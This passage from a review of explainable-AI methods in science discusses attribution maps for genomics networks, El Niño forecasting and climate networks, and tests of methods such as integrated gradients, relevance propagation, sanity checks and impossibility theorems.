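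In the published *Peer Review File*, an anonymous reviewer questioned the assumption of symmetry. Nucleosomes sometimes unwrap at one end, and a sequence that causes this would affect that end more than the other, so the subtraction would treat a real biological effect as bias. McAnany and colleagues called the assumption "a definite limitation". They retrained the bias model on regions where fragments varied little in length, which should exclude most partly unwrapped nucleosomes, and its predictions hardly changed. They also showed that the bias model's average profile was almost flat around the starts of genes, where nucleosomes form a regular pattern. These checks make large errors unlikely in yeast, but averages over many genes could hide a one-sided effect that occurs at only a few.

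### What the corrected network found

The strongest effects came from the motifs of two yeast proteins, Abf1 and Reb1, each of which influenced the predicted positions of four or five nucleosomes. The network also located 12,791 runs of the base A. Each had a weak effect, and conventional sequence searches could not find them without many false matches.

The influence of a motif often reached further in one direction than the other, as if something blocked it. To find such barriers, the team inserted a motif at every position in the yeast genome and compared the predicted changes on its two sides:

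$$L = E_{\text{left}} - E_{\text{right}}$$

A barrier lies where L switches from positive to negative, because a motif inserted on either side of a barrier mostly affects nucleosomes on that side. The search found 4,498 barriers.

The reviewer objected that this reasoning looked circular. Abf1 and Reb1 are known to hold nucleosomes in place, so a network trained on nucleosome positions has to learn that, and finding their motifs at places that resist change adds little. The researchers agreed that this part was unsurprising, but replied that most barriers are not near a known Abf1 or Reb1 motif and that many contain several runs of A.

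That reply only partly meets the objection, because the same network located both the barriers and the runs of A. Micro-C, an experiment that measures which parts of the genome touch each other, provides independent support. At the reviewer's request, the team compared the predicted barriers with Micro-C domain boundaries across the whole genome. Half the boundaries lay within 87 bp of a predicted barrier, while randomly chosen points were about ten times further away. The barriers therefore correspond to something in real cells, but nobody has yet shown that runs of A create them.

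Removing such a run and measuring whether the barrier disappeared would test this. The team instead searched for small edits that would move nucleosomes at the yeast gene *PHO5*. The first design created an Abf1 motif that shifted a nucleosome as predicted, and the submitted manuscript reported only that success. When the reviewer asked how often such designs worked, the team added two more, one of which failed.

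Another reviewer pointed out that the edits test the network and the search procedure more than they test PISA, and the researchers agreed. They also accept that PISA shows which sequence rules a network has learned but cannot identify the proteins responsible for those rules.

### Predicting differences between people

Human genomes provide a natural test of whether a network has learned what a sequence does. People differ at many single bases, and some of these variants change how open the DNA is. A useful network should predict which variants have this effect and whether they make the DNA more or less open.

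Pampari and colleagues trained ChromBPNet on data from one person's cells and tested it on about 500 variants that affect openness in cell lines from 70 other people. Predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.73 for the network trained on DNase-seq data and 0.76 for the one trained on ATAC-seq data. The correlation was 0.68 for a second set of 5,897 variants, for which people had inherited a different version from each parent and one copy of the DNA was more open than the other. Both copies are in the same cells, so differences in health or environment can't explain this result, but another variant nearby on the same copy could.

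Networks did worse on tests of gene activity. Those that predict activity usually take in much more DNA, because enhancers can be far from the genes they control. Enformer, for example, uses about 200,000 bp of sequence. In 2023, researchers compared predictions from Enformer and other such networks with gene activity in individual people and found that the networks often predicted the wrong direction of effect. A network can learn to tell active genes from inactive ones without learning what a single changed base will do, so good accuracy across the genome had not ruled out this failure.

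Enformer did predict the direction of changes in openness well. Pampari and colleagues infer that training on a single reference genome is not the main obstacle, and suspect that the networks fail to learn how distant enhancers act on genes. They also found that part of Enformer's apparent weakness came from its published scores, which added up changes over about 100,000 bp and so obscured local effects. When they used only the nearest 2,000 bp, the correlation with measured changes in openness rose from 0.56 to 0.73.

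AlphaGenome, described in *Nature* in 2026, is a newer model for predicting how variants affect gene regulation. Showing that it has overcome the problem found in 2023 would require comparing its predictions directly with gene activity in individuals and scoring whether they have the right direction. Good results on chromatin openness, or on averages across many people, would not be enough.

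## El Niño and global warming patterns: maps offered as climate insight

Climate scientists have only one Earth to study, so they can't compare many cases the way geneticists compare variants across people. They also can't experiment on it the way geneticists edit a cell, for example by cooling part of the Indian Ocean to see whether the Pacific warms a year later. The record is short, with fewer than 150 global maps of ocean temperature for each calendar month since 1871. Researchers therefore experiment on climate models, which use the laws of physics to calculate how air and water move, with approximate rules for processes too small to follow, such as cloud formation. They also train neural networks on the models' output. As with the simulated galaxies, a faithful explanation of such a network may describe the climate model rather than the real climate.

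### Forecasting El Niño more than a year ahead

El Niño is an irregular warming of the equatorial Pacific that changes weather around the world. The swings between El Niño and its cold counterpart, La Niña, are called the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, or ENSO. Scientists track ENSO with the Niño3.4 index, which averages the departure from normal sea surface temperature over a box in the equatorial Pacific. Physical forecasting systems have had little success predicting ENSO more than a year ahead. In *Deep learning for multi-year ENSO forecasts*, Ham, Kim and Luo (2019) tried to extend that range with a convolutional network.

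The network used maps of the ocean's surface temperature and the average temperature of its top 300 metres over three consecutive months to predict the Niño3.4 index up to 23 months ahead. Because observations were scarce, the researchers trained it first on simulations from 21 climate models and then, briefly, on reconstructed observations from 1871 to 1973. They tested it on data from 1984 to 2017, leaving a ten-year gap so that slow changes in the ocean could not link the training and test periods.

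The correlation between the networks' forecasts and observations stayed above 0.5, a common threshold for a useful forecast, up to 17 months ahead. A leading physical system scored 0.37 at that lead time. For winter forecasts made 18 months ahead, the networks scored 0.64 and the physical system 0.49. These differences are less certain than the confidence intervals suggest, because the researchers resampled their ensemble of networks, not the years, and so left out the uncertainty from having so few events. *Variability of ENSO Forecast Skill in 2‐Year Global Reforecasts* warns that testing on two or three recent decades makes estimates of skill very uncertain. If the 34 winters were independent, an ordinary 95 per cent interval for a correlation of 0.64 would run from about 0.4 to 0.8.

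To see which regions mattered, Ham and colleagues made heat maps from the network's last convolutional layer, which divides the input map into 18 by 6 cells. Each cell (x, y) sends a signal zₙ(x, y) to neuron n in the next layer, and the output adds up the neurons with weights wₙ. Leaving out constants, the forecast V and the heat map h are

$$V=\sum_n w_n \tanh\Big(\sum_{x,y} z_n(x,y)\Big), \qquad h(x,y)=\sum_n w_n \tanh\big(z_n(x,y)\big)$$

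The function tanh levels off at 1, so the heat map lacks completeness. If two cells each send a signal of 1 to a neuron, each receives a score of 0.76, for a total of 1.52, although the neuron's output is 0.96. The map is also coarse. The published filter sizes imply that each cell can reflect data from an area about 145 degrees of longitude wide and 65 degrees of latitude high. A high score in the Indian Ocean may therefore partly reflect water in the western Pacific.

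The 18-month forecast of the very strong 1997/98 El Niño used data from mid-1996, and its map highlighted the tropical western Pacific, the Indian Ocean and the subtropical Atlantic. Ham and colleagues gave a physical explanation for each. Heat had built up below the surface of the western Pacific. A cool southwestern Indian Ocean contributed to a negative Indian Ocean Dipole, in which the west is unusually cool compared with the east. This led to westerly winds over the Pacific that favour El Niño. Cool water in the Atlantic influenced El Niño through the atmosphere and ocean of the North Pacific. Earlier studies had proposed all of these links.

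*Spatiotemporal neural network with attention mechanism for El Niño forecasts* maps the regions that another network weighted most heavily. These maps give a different picture of the same event, highlighting the central Pacific for 1997/98 and two other El Niños. The two results need not conflict, because these maps used data from only several months before each event, when the Pacific itself may be more informative.

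Ham and colleagues based their most novel claim on a separate network, which predicted a year ahead whether an El Niño would be strongest in the central Pacific, the eastern Pacific or a mixture of the two. It was right 66.7 per cent of the time, while 95 per cent of random forecasts scored between 12.5 and 62.5 per cent. For central Pacific events, its heat maps highlighted areas of the South Pacific and Indian Ocean that nobody had reported as precursors. The researchers trained this network only on climate models and drew each ocean's pattern from the two events with the highest scores. They concluded that such networks could be a powerful tool for revealing how ENSO works, but called for studies of the physical mechanism because the sample was small.

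### Testing the precursors

Other scientists soon questioned the Atlantic link. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Spurious North Tropical Atlantic precursors to El Niño*, pointed out that El Niño peaks in winter and warms the northern tropical Atlantic about four months later. If La Niña arrives a year after El Niño, as it often does, the warm Atlantic precedes La Niña by 12 − 4 = 8 months without having caused it. If La Niña arrives two years after El Niño, the lead is 24 − 4 = 20 months. This fits the observations, in which the lead was about 20 months before the 1990s and has been about 8 months since then, when ENSO has tended to change phase faster.

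The team then imposed regular ENSO cycles on the Pacific in a climate model, so that the Pacific could affect the Atlantic but not the other way round. The Atlantic still appeared to lead, by 8 months in a two-year cycle and by 20 months in a four-year cycle.

The same thing could mislead someone reading a heat map. Ham and colleagues' network received only three months of data, so when it forecast from early summer, it had no data on the Pacific from the previous winter. The Atlantic carries a trace of the Pacific's state that winter, which the network could use to improve its forecast. A faithful heat map would then highlight the Atlantic even if the Atlantic had no influence on El Niño. Zhang and colleagues did not examine the network, so this is only a possibility.

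The Indian Ocean link has more support. In *Explainable El Niño predictability from climate mode interactions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simple model with equations for how heat builds up in and drains from the equatorial Pacific and how this process interacts with eight patterns of ocean temperature elsewhere. Its forecasts were about as good as those of the best networks. By setting one pattern to neutral at the start of a forecast and running the forecast again, they estimated that the Indian Ocean Dipole of autumn 1996 made the 1997/98 El Niño about 0.4 °C warmer. They also found that a warm northern tropical Atlantic lowered the Niño3.4 index by about 0.3 °C over the following 6 to 12 months. This conflicts with the 2021 conclusion, even though Jin and Stuecker worked on both studies.

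Zhao and colleagues experimented on equations, not on the ocean, and fitted the strength of each interaction to observations. Their main period, 1979 to 2022, contains only seven El Niños by their definition. Their model includes ENSO's own rhythm, which helps guard against the error that Zhang and colleagues described, but only if the equations represent that rhythm well. When fitted to 1950–1999, the model forecast 2002–2022 well, which supports the model as a whole more than any single interaction in it.

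Zhao and colleagues also fitted their equations to the output of 91 climate-model simulations. The forecasts were consistently worse than those based on observations, but improved when the researchers replaced the simulated influence of other oceans with the observed one. So climate models tend to misrepresent the same interactions that Ham and colleagues hoped to learn about from their heat maps. Ham and colleagues gave the network that forecast the index a second round of training on observations, which may have corrected some of this, but the network that predicted El Niño types had no such correction.

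Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Tropical basin interactions reduce spring predictability barrier of ENSO*, tested how the other oceans affect El Niño forecasts, using a new network, GL-Geoformer, that forecasts winds and ocean temperatures throughout the tropics. With all the oceans included, its forecasts were useful up to 17 months ahead. This fell to 15 months without the Atlantic, 12 without the Indian Ocean, and 11 without either. They do not describe retraining the network for these tests, so some of the loss may have come from giving it unfamiliar inputs.

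They also ran the network over simulated decades while holding surface temperatures in the Indian Ocean or the Atlantic to their observed values. It reproduced the general pattern of correlations between those oceans and El Niño. But they had trained it on climate models, so it could have learned the models' mistakes about how the oceans interact. Zhao and colleagues fitted their model to observations, so the network's agreement with it is still useful evidence. Together, the two studies make it likely that the Indian Ocean helps predict El Niño, and fairly likely that it influences El Niño.

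The new precursors of central Pacific events remain largely untested. Zhao and colleagues found that warming in the South Pacific can strengthen an El Niño six to nine months later, and that a temperature pattern in the southern Indian Ocean can change the index by about 0.2 °C. These results make it plausible that both oceans influence El Niño, but they concern its strength, not its type. A more direct test would add the highlighted patterns to several physical climate models and check whether central Pacific events become more common.

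### Guessing the year from a temperature map

Other researchers use networks to look for signs of human influence on the climate. Barnes, Toms and colleagues (2020), in *Indicator patterns of forced change learned by an artificial neural network*, trained a network to work out the year from a global map of annual average temperature. They already knew the year, so the answers themselves were of little interest. They chose the task because 29 climate models with similar greenhouse gas and aerosol emissions produce different weather in any given year, so a network has to find changes that the models share to date a map from a model it has not seen.

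The maps covered 1920 to 2099. The researchers trained the network on 23 simulations and tested it on the other six. The network gave a probability for each decade, and the researchers combined these into a year. For example, a probability of 0.9 for the decade centred on 1985 and 0.1 for the one centred on 1975 gives 1984. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score for the most likely decade among the neurons of the previous layer and continues backwards until each point on the map has a share.

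The regions that best indicated a map's year changed over time. The network had trained only on simulations, but it also dated real temperature maps from 1956 to 2018 with reasonable accuracy, so it had learned something that holds outside the climate models. This result is weaker evidence for the regional patterns, because a network could roughly date the maps from overall warming alone.

A region can also score high without having a strong warming signal of its own. El Niño temporarily warms much of the planet, so a good model might subtract the warmth of the tropical Pacific before estimating the year. Pacific temperature would then be a suppressor variable, like age in the blood pressure example.

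Barnes and colleagues chose training settings that gave both high accuracy and interpretable patterns. They report that other settings led to the same conclusions, but choosing a network partly for its readable maps makes the maps more likely to match what researchers expect. They also changed the observed maps in small steps until the network gave the right year. They treated these changes as clues to where climate models are wrong, but the changes could also have compensated for errors in the network.

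In these simulations, greenhouse gases and aerosols changed together. Aerosols are tiny airborne particles, and those from industry mostly cool the planet. Labe and Barnes (2021), in *Detecting Climate Signals Using Explainable AI With Single‐Forcing Large Ensembles*, separated the two with three sets of simulations from one climate model, CESM1. Everything changed in the first set, aerosols stayed at their 1920 levels in the second, and greenhouse gases stayed at their 1920 levels in the third. They trained a separate network on each set. The North Atlantic, the Southern Ocean and Southeast Asia were especially important for dating the maps, mainly before the early 21st century.

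Holding one influence fixed in a simulator is an intervention, so it supports causal claims about CESM1 better than the earlier design could. However, errors in how CESM1 represents aerosols would carry over into the results. The relevance method also needs checking, because Labe and Barnes used a version related to deep Taylor decomposition, whose maps barely changed when the gravitational lensing researchers randomized their network. That doesn't show that the climate maps are wrong, but randomizing the climate network would be an informative test of them.

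When the researchers gave the networks real temperature maps, the network trained on constant aerosols predicted years that correlated best with the true ones, even though real aerosols had changed. This may be because CESM1's aerosols cool the planet too much or in the wrong places, or because warming from greenhouse gases alone is easier to put in order. Correlation measures how well the predicted years follow the order of the true ones, so a network could score well even if it placed every map ten years too late.

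### Comparing AI weather models with physical ones

Weather researchers have a stricter test, because they can calculate the same kind of explanation for a network and for a physical model. They choose a forecast quantity, such as the energy of the wind over a certain area, and calculate its gradient with respect to each starting value. For a network, these gradients make up a saliency map. For a physical model, meteorologists get them from a companion program called an adjoint, which they have long used to trace the sources of forecast errors. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, review two such comparisons, by Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025) and by Tian and colleagues (2026):

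| AI model | Physical model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SFNO | COAMPS | Both were most sensitive to the same narrow band of moisture before the storm Xynthia, but the AI model's map was smoother |
| GraphCast | MPAS-A | GraphCast was falsely sensitive to conditions at the perturbed location, lacked the expected upstream pattern and overestimated sensitivity to moisture about tenfold |
| NeuralGCM, which combines a network with physical equations | MPAS-A | NeuralGCM's sensitivities were noisy from one height to another |

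Tian and colleagues had calculated the gradients exactly, so the explanation of GraphCast was faithful, and the error was in what the network had learned. Researchers can therefore use an exact gradient to detect a false mechanism when they have a physical model to compare it with. But the physical model has its own errors, and agreement on one storm is weak evidence about others. Accurate forecasts can't replace this comparison, because Higgs and colleagues found that a network could forecast a simple chaotic system well even where its sensitivities were wrong.

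Vonich and Hakim (2026) used GraphCast's gradients to adjust the starting conditions of its forecasts, which reduced its ten-day errors by 86 per cent. Higgs and colleagues interpret this as a way to find errors in the data used to start forecasts. But the adjustments may also have compensated for errors in GraphCast, as in the altered temperature maps. Researchers could help separate these two effects by starting a physical model from the adjusted conditions and checking whether its forecasts also improve.

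Researchers have also begun to change a network's internal activity. In another study that Higgs and colleagues review, Fear and colleagues (2025) used a network trained on simulations of physical systems such as fluids, rather than a weather model. They compared its internal activity across physical regimes to find patterns that represented concepts such as a vortex. Adding such a pattern to the network's activity produced the corresponding behaviour, and subtracting it suppressed that behaviour. The same patterns also worked in a simulated chemical reaction. These results show that the patterns control the network's output, but not that the output obeys the laws of the system. Researchers could test that by comparing the altered output with a conventional simulation started from the same conditions.

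### Agreement with what experts already believe

Most climate studies have no adjoint to compare their maps with, so experts judge whether a map makes physical sense. Ham and colleagues described their network's precursors as "physically reasonable". *Explained predictions of strong eastern Pacific El Niño events using deep learning* describes a system that gives relevance maps to human forecasters, who can compare them with maps from past events to decide how far to trust a forecast.

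Checking a map against known physics is useful for known patterns. Decades of research connect heat stored in the western Pacific with El Niño. If a network was trained only to make forecasts and its map highlights that heat, the network has probably learned something real, and the map is probably not just noise. A map that makes no physical sense would be a good reason to look for a mistake.

But even for known patterns, a sensible map may not describe the network correctly. In *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022) give the example of a map that highlights a cat's ears, which people find convincing even though it does not prove that the network used the ears. Several different maps can also be plausible at once. In a 2023 study that Higgs and colleagues describe, Mamalakis and colleagues explained a network's estimate of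 global temperature using different baselines. The map highlighted the tropics and subtropics when the baseline was 0 °C, but land and mid-latitude oceans when it was the climate of 1850–1880. Both maps made physical sense as answers to different questions, so researchers could not tell from plausibility which one suited a particular scientific claim.

Experts and networks can also share a mistake, since both learn from the same short record and the same climate models. The Atlantic precursor agreed with published research when Ham and colleagues reported it, but Zhang and colleagues later argued that this research had mistaken an effect of ENSO for a cause. The agreement therefore did not independently confirm the precursor.

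Experts have no established result to compare a new pattern with. They can only ask whether a physical explanation is possible, and it often is, because winds and currents connect distant regions. Suppose a network highlights 100 unfamiliar regions, of which 10 have a real influence, and experts can find a plausible explanation for 90 per cent of those 10 and 60 per cent of the other 90. They would then have explanations for 9 regions with a real influence and 54 without one, so only one in seven of the regions they could explain would have a real influence.

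New observations would be a better test, but a slow one. At the rate of seven El Niños in 44 years, collecting another 20 would take about 125 years, and only some of those would be of the central Pacific type. In the meantime, the best evidence for a new precursor would come from experiments in several physical models that do not share the same errors.

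## Tests of explanation methods on problems with known answers

Researchers can test the methods that produce attribution maps without waiting for more El Niños. They can invent a rule that turns inputs into outputs, calculate from the rule how much each input contributed, train a network on examples of the rule, and compare each method's scores with the right answers. Such a known-answer test can show that a method fails even under good conditions, but it cannot confirm any claim about nature.

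### Choosing a rule with a known explanation

The rule must have an undisputed explanation, which excludes many functions. For the minimum of two numbers, for example, integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the credit differently, and neither is mistaken. Researchers therefore often use a sum in which each input has its own function:

$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_d(x_d)$$

The functions can be nonlinear, but the inputs do not interact. The true contribution of input i relative to a baseline x′ is Cᵢ(xᵢ) − Cᵢ(x′ᵢ).

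Suppose the output is a region's extra rainfall in millimetres, and the inputs are the temperatures of two patches of ocean, in degrees above normal. The first patch adds 3 mm per degree up to one degree, and each further degree removes 1 mm, so C₁(x₁) is 3x₁ when x₁ ≤ 1 and 4 − x₁ when x₁ > 1. The second adds 2 mm per degree. If the patches are 3 and 1 degrees above normal, they contribute 1 mm and 2 mm, for a total of 3 mm.

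| | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|
| True contribution, compared with normal temperatures | 1 | 2 |
| True contribution, compared with a first patch already 1 degree warm | −2 | 2 |
| Gradient | −1 | 2 |
| Input times gradient | −3 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 1 | 2 |

The gradient is correct, because warming the first patch slightly more would reduce the rainfall. But the patch's warmth has added 1 mm compared with normal conditions. The gradient is in millimetres per degree and the contribution is in millimetres, so they measure different things. Changing the baseline changes the sign of the first patch's contribution, and each value is correct for its baseline. Only input-times-gradient gives a wrong answer, because it assumes the slope is the same all the way from zero to the current input.

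### A million artificial ocean maps

Mamalakis and colleagues built a larger test of this kind. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 points correlated as in the real ocean. At each point, a function made of straight segments turned the temperature into a contribution, and the output was the sum of these contributions. Every function was zero at normal temperature, so each point's true attribution, relative to a baseline of normal temperatures, was the value of its function.

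A network trained on 900,000 of the maps accounted for slightly more than 99 per cent of the variation in the output for the other 100,000, compared with 65 per cent for linear regression. The researchers wanted a nearly perfect network so that they would not blame the explanation methods for the network's mistakes. They then measured the correlation between each method's map and the true one.

Input times gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion averaged about 0.8. The gradient averaged about zero, which mostly shows that it answers a different question.

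For a sum of separate functions, integrated gradients and occlusion with a zero baseline give exactly the true contributions. If the network had learned the rule perfectly, both methods would therefore have scored 1, apart from small numerical errors. They scored only 0.8, so the network must have learned a somewhat different function despite its 99 per cent accuracy. Neighbouring points have similar temperatures, so a network can probably give one point more weight and its neighbour less with little effect on its predictions.

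The test also exposed a problem with one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that passes a prediction's score back through the network. The usual rule divides a neuron's relevance R among its inputs in proportion to their contributions z:

$$R_i = \frac{z_i}{\sum_k z_k}\,R$$

In this version, if two inputs contribute +6 and −4 to a neuron with a relevance of 2, they receive relevances of +6 and −4. It also scored about 0.8. Another version uses only positive contributions, so the same inputs receive 2 and 0. In one example, it marked the whole Atlantic as raising the output when the Atlantic had lowered it. This can happen when an input raises the output through one neuron and lowers it by more through another, because the rule counts only the first effect. Deep Taylor decomposition, which failed the randomization test in the gravitational lensing study, gave similar results.

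### Circles, squares and a change of units

A follow-up paper, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022), tested convolutional networks, which climate scientists often use for maps. Each image contained circular and square frames, and the network classified it by which shape covered more area. With a blank image as the baseline, every pixel in a square counts towards the answer "squares" and every pixel in a circle counts against that answer. The network was right more than 99 per cent of the time.

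| Method | Ocean maps | Circles and squares |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Relevance propagation, usual rule | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Relevance propagation, positive contributions only | Confused the signs | 0.1–0.2 |
| Relevance propagation, both rules combined | Not tested | 0.8–0.9 |
| Deep SHAP, an approximation to Shapley values | Not tested | 0.5–0.6 |

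The ocean scores are averages over all the test maps, while the other scores come from a few examples. The researchers report a similar ranking across many images, though. The methods that did best on the ocean maps did only moderately well on these images. One reason is that gradients become noisier as networks get deeper.

The true attribution is also more debatable in this test because it gives every pixel in a square equal credit, while a network might recognise squares by their corners. A method that highlighted the corners would then describe the network correctly but receive a lower score.

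The researchers next subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that the frames had a value of 0 and the background −1. They adjusted the network's first layer to cancel the change, which left every prediction the same. Climate scientists make a similar shift when they convert kelvin to degrees Celsius. Yet input times gradient, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero and most versions of relevance propagation now scored the insides of the frames as zero, because these methods give every zero input a score of zero, even when the zero is informative. Deep SHAP takes its reference values from the training data, so its map stayed much the same.

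Finally, the team applied the methods to a deeper network that counted atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air, in climate simulations. Nobody knew the correct attribution, and the network was right only 62 per cent of the time. The gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients produced maps that were too noisy to interpret. Mamalakis and colleagues recommend using several methods and considering their known weaknesses.

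### Explanations derived from the equations of a chaotic system

Tests based on sums leave out interactions, which are common in weather and climate. Higgs and colleagues included them by using the Lorenz-63 equations, a simple model of a fluid heated from below:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y-x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28-z)-y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z$$

The solution moves around two lobes and occasionally crosses from one to the other. Small changes in the starting point usually make little difference to a short forecast that starts on a lobe, but in the corridor between the lobes they can determine which lobe the solution enters.

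The team trained a network to predict x, y and z a quarter of a time unit ahead, and it reached an R² of 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They used only the equations, not the network, to calculate how a small change in each starting value affects each forecast value. These nine slopes are the physical reference for the network's gradient. The team weighted them by the starting values to get a reference for input times gradient, and averaged them along a path from a baseline to get one for integrated gradients.

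The researchers compared seven methods with these references at 500 points:

| Reference used | Agreement on sign | Correlation of magnitudes |
|---|---|---|
| The one built for that kind of method | 0.90–1.00 | 0.86–0.99 |
| One built for another kind of method | 0.65–0.76 | 0.19–0.33 |

The range 0.86–0.99 leaves out relevance propagation with positive contributions only, which again behaved differently. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with those of input times gradient, compared with 0.95 for two other relevance rules. The scores from integrated gradients also depended on the baseline. With the average state as the baseline, the method treated the two lobes about equally. When the researchers moved the baseline to the far edge of the left lobe, the scores fell almost to zero near that edge and grew towards the right lobe.

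These results show that a method can look poor because a researcher has judged it by the wrong question. They also show that the network had learned much of the physics, but not equally well everywhere. For six of the seven methods, the explanations agreed best with the matching reference in the unstable corridor and worst on the lobes. The rank correlations between explanation error and a measure of local instability ranged from −0.46 to −0.80. Forecast errors grew slightly with the same measure (a correlation of 0.23), so the explanations matched the physics least well where the forecasts tended to be best.

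Higgs and colleagues suggest that forecasts on the lobes are easy because errors grow slowly there, so a network can predict well with the wrong slopes. In the corridor, it has to get the most important slope roughly right to predict well. Part of the pattern may also arise because they measured agreement by comparing the overall direction of the nine scores, which is easier to match when one or two dominate, as in the corridor. Either way, a low forecast error is poor evidence that the explanation at the same place is correct.

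### Checking a network against chemical rules

Drug researchers hope that a network trained to predict which molecules bind to a protein will reveal which parts of a molecule make it bind. To test this, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues invented 16 rules for binding in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018). The journal version appeared in 2019 as *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry*.

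Each rule required the presence or absence of up to four small groups of atoms. The team applied the rules to real molecules from a public database, balanced the data so that every combination of groups was equally common, and trained two kinds of network on each rule. They used integrated gradients to score every atom, then measured how well the scores separated atoms in the rule from the others. A value of 1 means every atom in the rule scored higher than every atom outside it, and random scores would give 0.5. They used the same scale to measure how well the networks separated binding from non-binding molecules.

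| Groups required for binding | Predictions (two networks) | Attributions (two networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Phenyl | 0.995, 1.0 | 0.98, 0.99 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.77, 0.61 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.995, 0.99 | 0.70, 0.60 |

The predictions were nearly perfect for almost every rule, but the attributions generally got worse as the rules became more complicated. To find out whether the attribution method or the networks had caused this, the researchers altered molecules at the atoms with unexpected scores. In one case, a small change that left all three required groups in place lowered a network's predicted probability of binding from 97 per cent to 20 per cent. The researchers found at least one such failure for every rule without a high attribution score and concluded that the networks had learned the wrong rules. Integrated gradients had described the networks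 well enough to reveal these mistakes.

That is good evidence for the cases they examined, although networks often have some inputs that fool them. Searching for similar failures under the rules with high attribution scores would have been a useful comparison.

Chemists do not choose molecules at random, so some groups tend to occur together in the database. The networks could use one group as a sign of another and still pass the ordinary test, because the held-out molecules have the same pattern.

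McCloskey and colleagues turned this into a test that other scientists can use on their own data. A researcher keeps the real molecules but replaces the laboratory results with labels that follow a hypothesis about binding. The researcher then trains a network on these labels and checks whether its attributions recover the hypothesis. The team tried this with molecules tested against the protein ADRB2, using a hypothetical rule that required a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain attached to a charged nitrogen group. The network's predictions scored 1.0, but its attributions scored only 0.11. The network relied mainly on the nitrogen group, and it predicted a 99.5 per cent probability of binding for a molecule that broke the rule.

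The test shows that this network would probably not have learned the rule from these molecules even if the hypothesis were true. An attribution map from a network trained on the real results would therefore be weak evidence for or against the hypothesis, and the test itself does not show whether the hypothesis is true.

### Inputs that carry the same information

The chemistry networks went wrong partly because some groups of atoms occur together. Correlated inputs are an even bigger problem in geoscience, where neighbouring places have similar weather and temperature, pressure and wind vary together. In the extreme case, two inputs are always equal. If the output is x₁ and x₂ always equals x₁, then every network of the form

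$$f(x) = w\,x_1 + (1-w)\,x_2$$

predicts perfectly, whatever the value of w. When both inputs are 2, the attributions with a zero baseline are 2 and 0 if w is 1, 0 and 2 if w is 0, and 6 and −4 if w is 3. All three describe their networks faithfully, and no test on similar data can show which one matches the real mechanism.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual inputs can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. It also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of inputs together. In the example, the combined score is 2 for every w. However, a grouped score cannot show which member of the group is the cause.

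Shapley values and integrated gradients evaluate the network on mixtures of the actual input and the baseline. When inputs are strongly correlated, many of these mixtures could never occur in nature, and the network's output for them may be meaningless. Higgs and colleagues say nobody has measured this effect for realistic models of the Earth, but they cite early experiments on artificial data by Krell and colleagues (2025) that suggest it is significant.

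Researchers sometimes remove inputs until no strong correlations remain. Hunt and Turner did this in a 2024 monsoon storm study, which Higgs and colleagues reviewed, with a correlation of 0.5 as the limit. Removing inputs makes the scores more stable, but a remaining input may get credit for a removed one. Retraining has a similar limitation. In a 2022 study of air pollution, Kim and colleagues found that a small subset of inputs had about 80 per cent of the relevance, and a network trained on it alone was not significantly less accurate. The subset was enough for prediction, but correlated inputs outside it could still have been the real causes.

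### Randomizing the network or its training labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that do not require a known answer. The first, which the lensing researchers later used, randomizes a network's parameters, either all at once or layer by layer. The second trains a new network on images whose labels have been shuffled. This network can memorize the shuffled labels, but it cannot learn any real connection between images and labels. If its saliency maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps cannot be explaining that connection.

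The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the parameters were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training.

After randomization, the signs of the scores from integrated gradients and input times gradient no longer matched those in the original maps, but the shape of the bird in the picture was still visible. Both methods multiply gradients by the input or by its difference from a baseline, so some of the picture shows through regardless of what the network has learned. People who judge such a map by eye could easily mistake the bird's shape for an explanation.

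A method can pass a sanity check without being faithful. Failing is more informative, but the result can depend on the images. If a picture contains only one object, maps from trained and random networks may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate networks to identify one or the other. Guided backpropagation, which had failed earlier, passed this test because its maps highlighted the correct object and looked different from those of a random network. The earlier failure does not mean the method is useless for every problem, but researchers would need evidence that it works for theirs.

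### A theorem about what attributions can show

Tests cover only particular examples, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a general limit on methods that have both completeness and linearity. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

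Suppose someone uses only the scores to decide whether raising an input would raise or lower the model's output. Let the sensitivity be the chance of correctly recognising a model whose output rises, and the specificity the chance of correctly recognising one whose output falls, each for the hardest model of its kind. The theorem implies that

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Someone who ignored the scores and tossed a coin would get exactly 1.

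In the rainfall example, the first patch is 3 degrees above normal and has a score of 1 relative to a baseline of zero, although its function is falling at that point. The function x₁/3 also equals 0 at zero and 1 at 3 degrees, so it gets the same score, but it is rising. Completeness ties the score to the function's values at these two endpoints, and many different curves pass through both.

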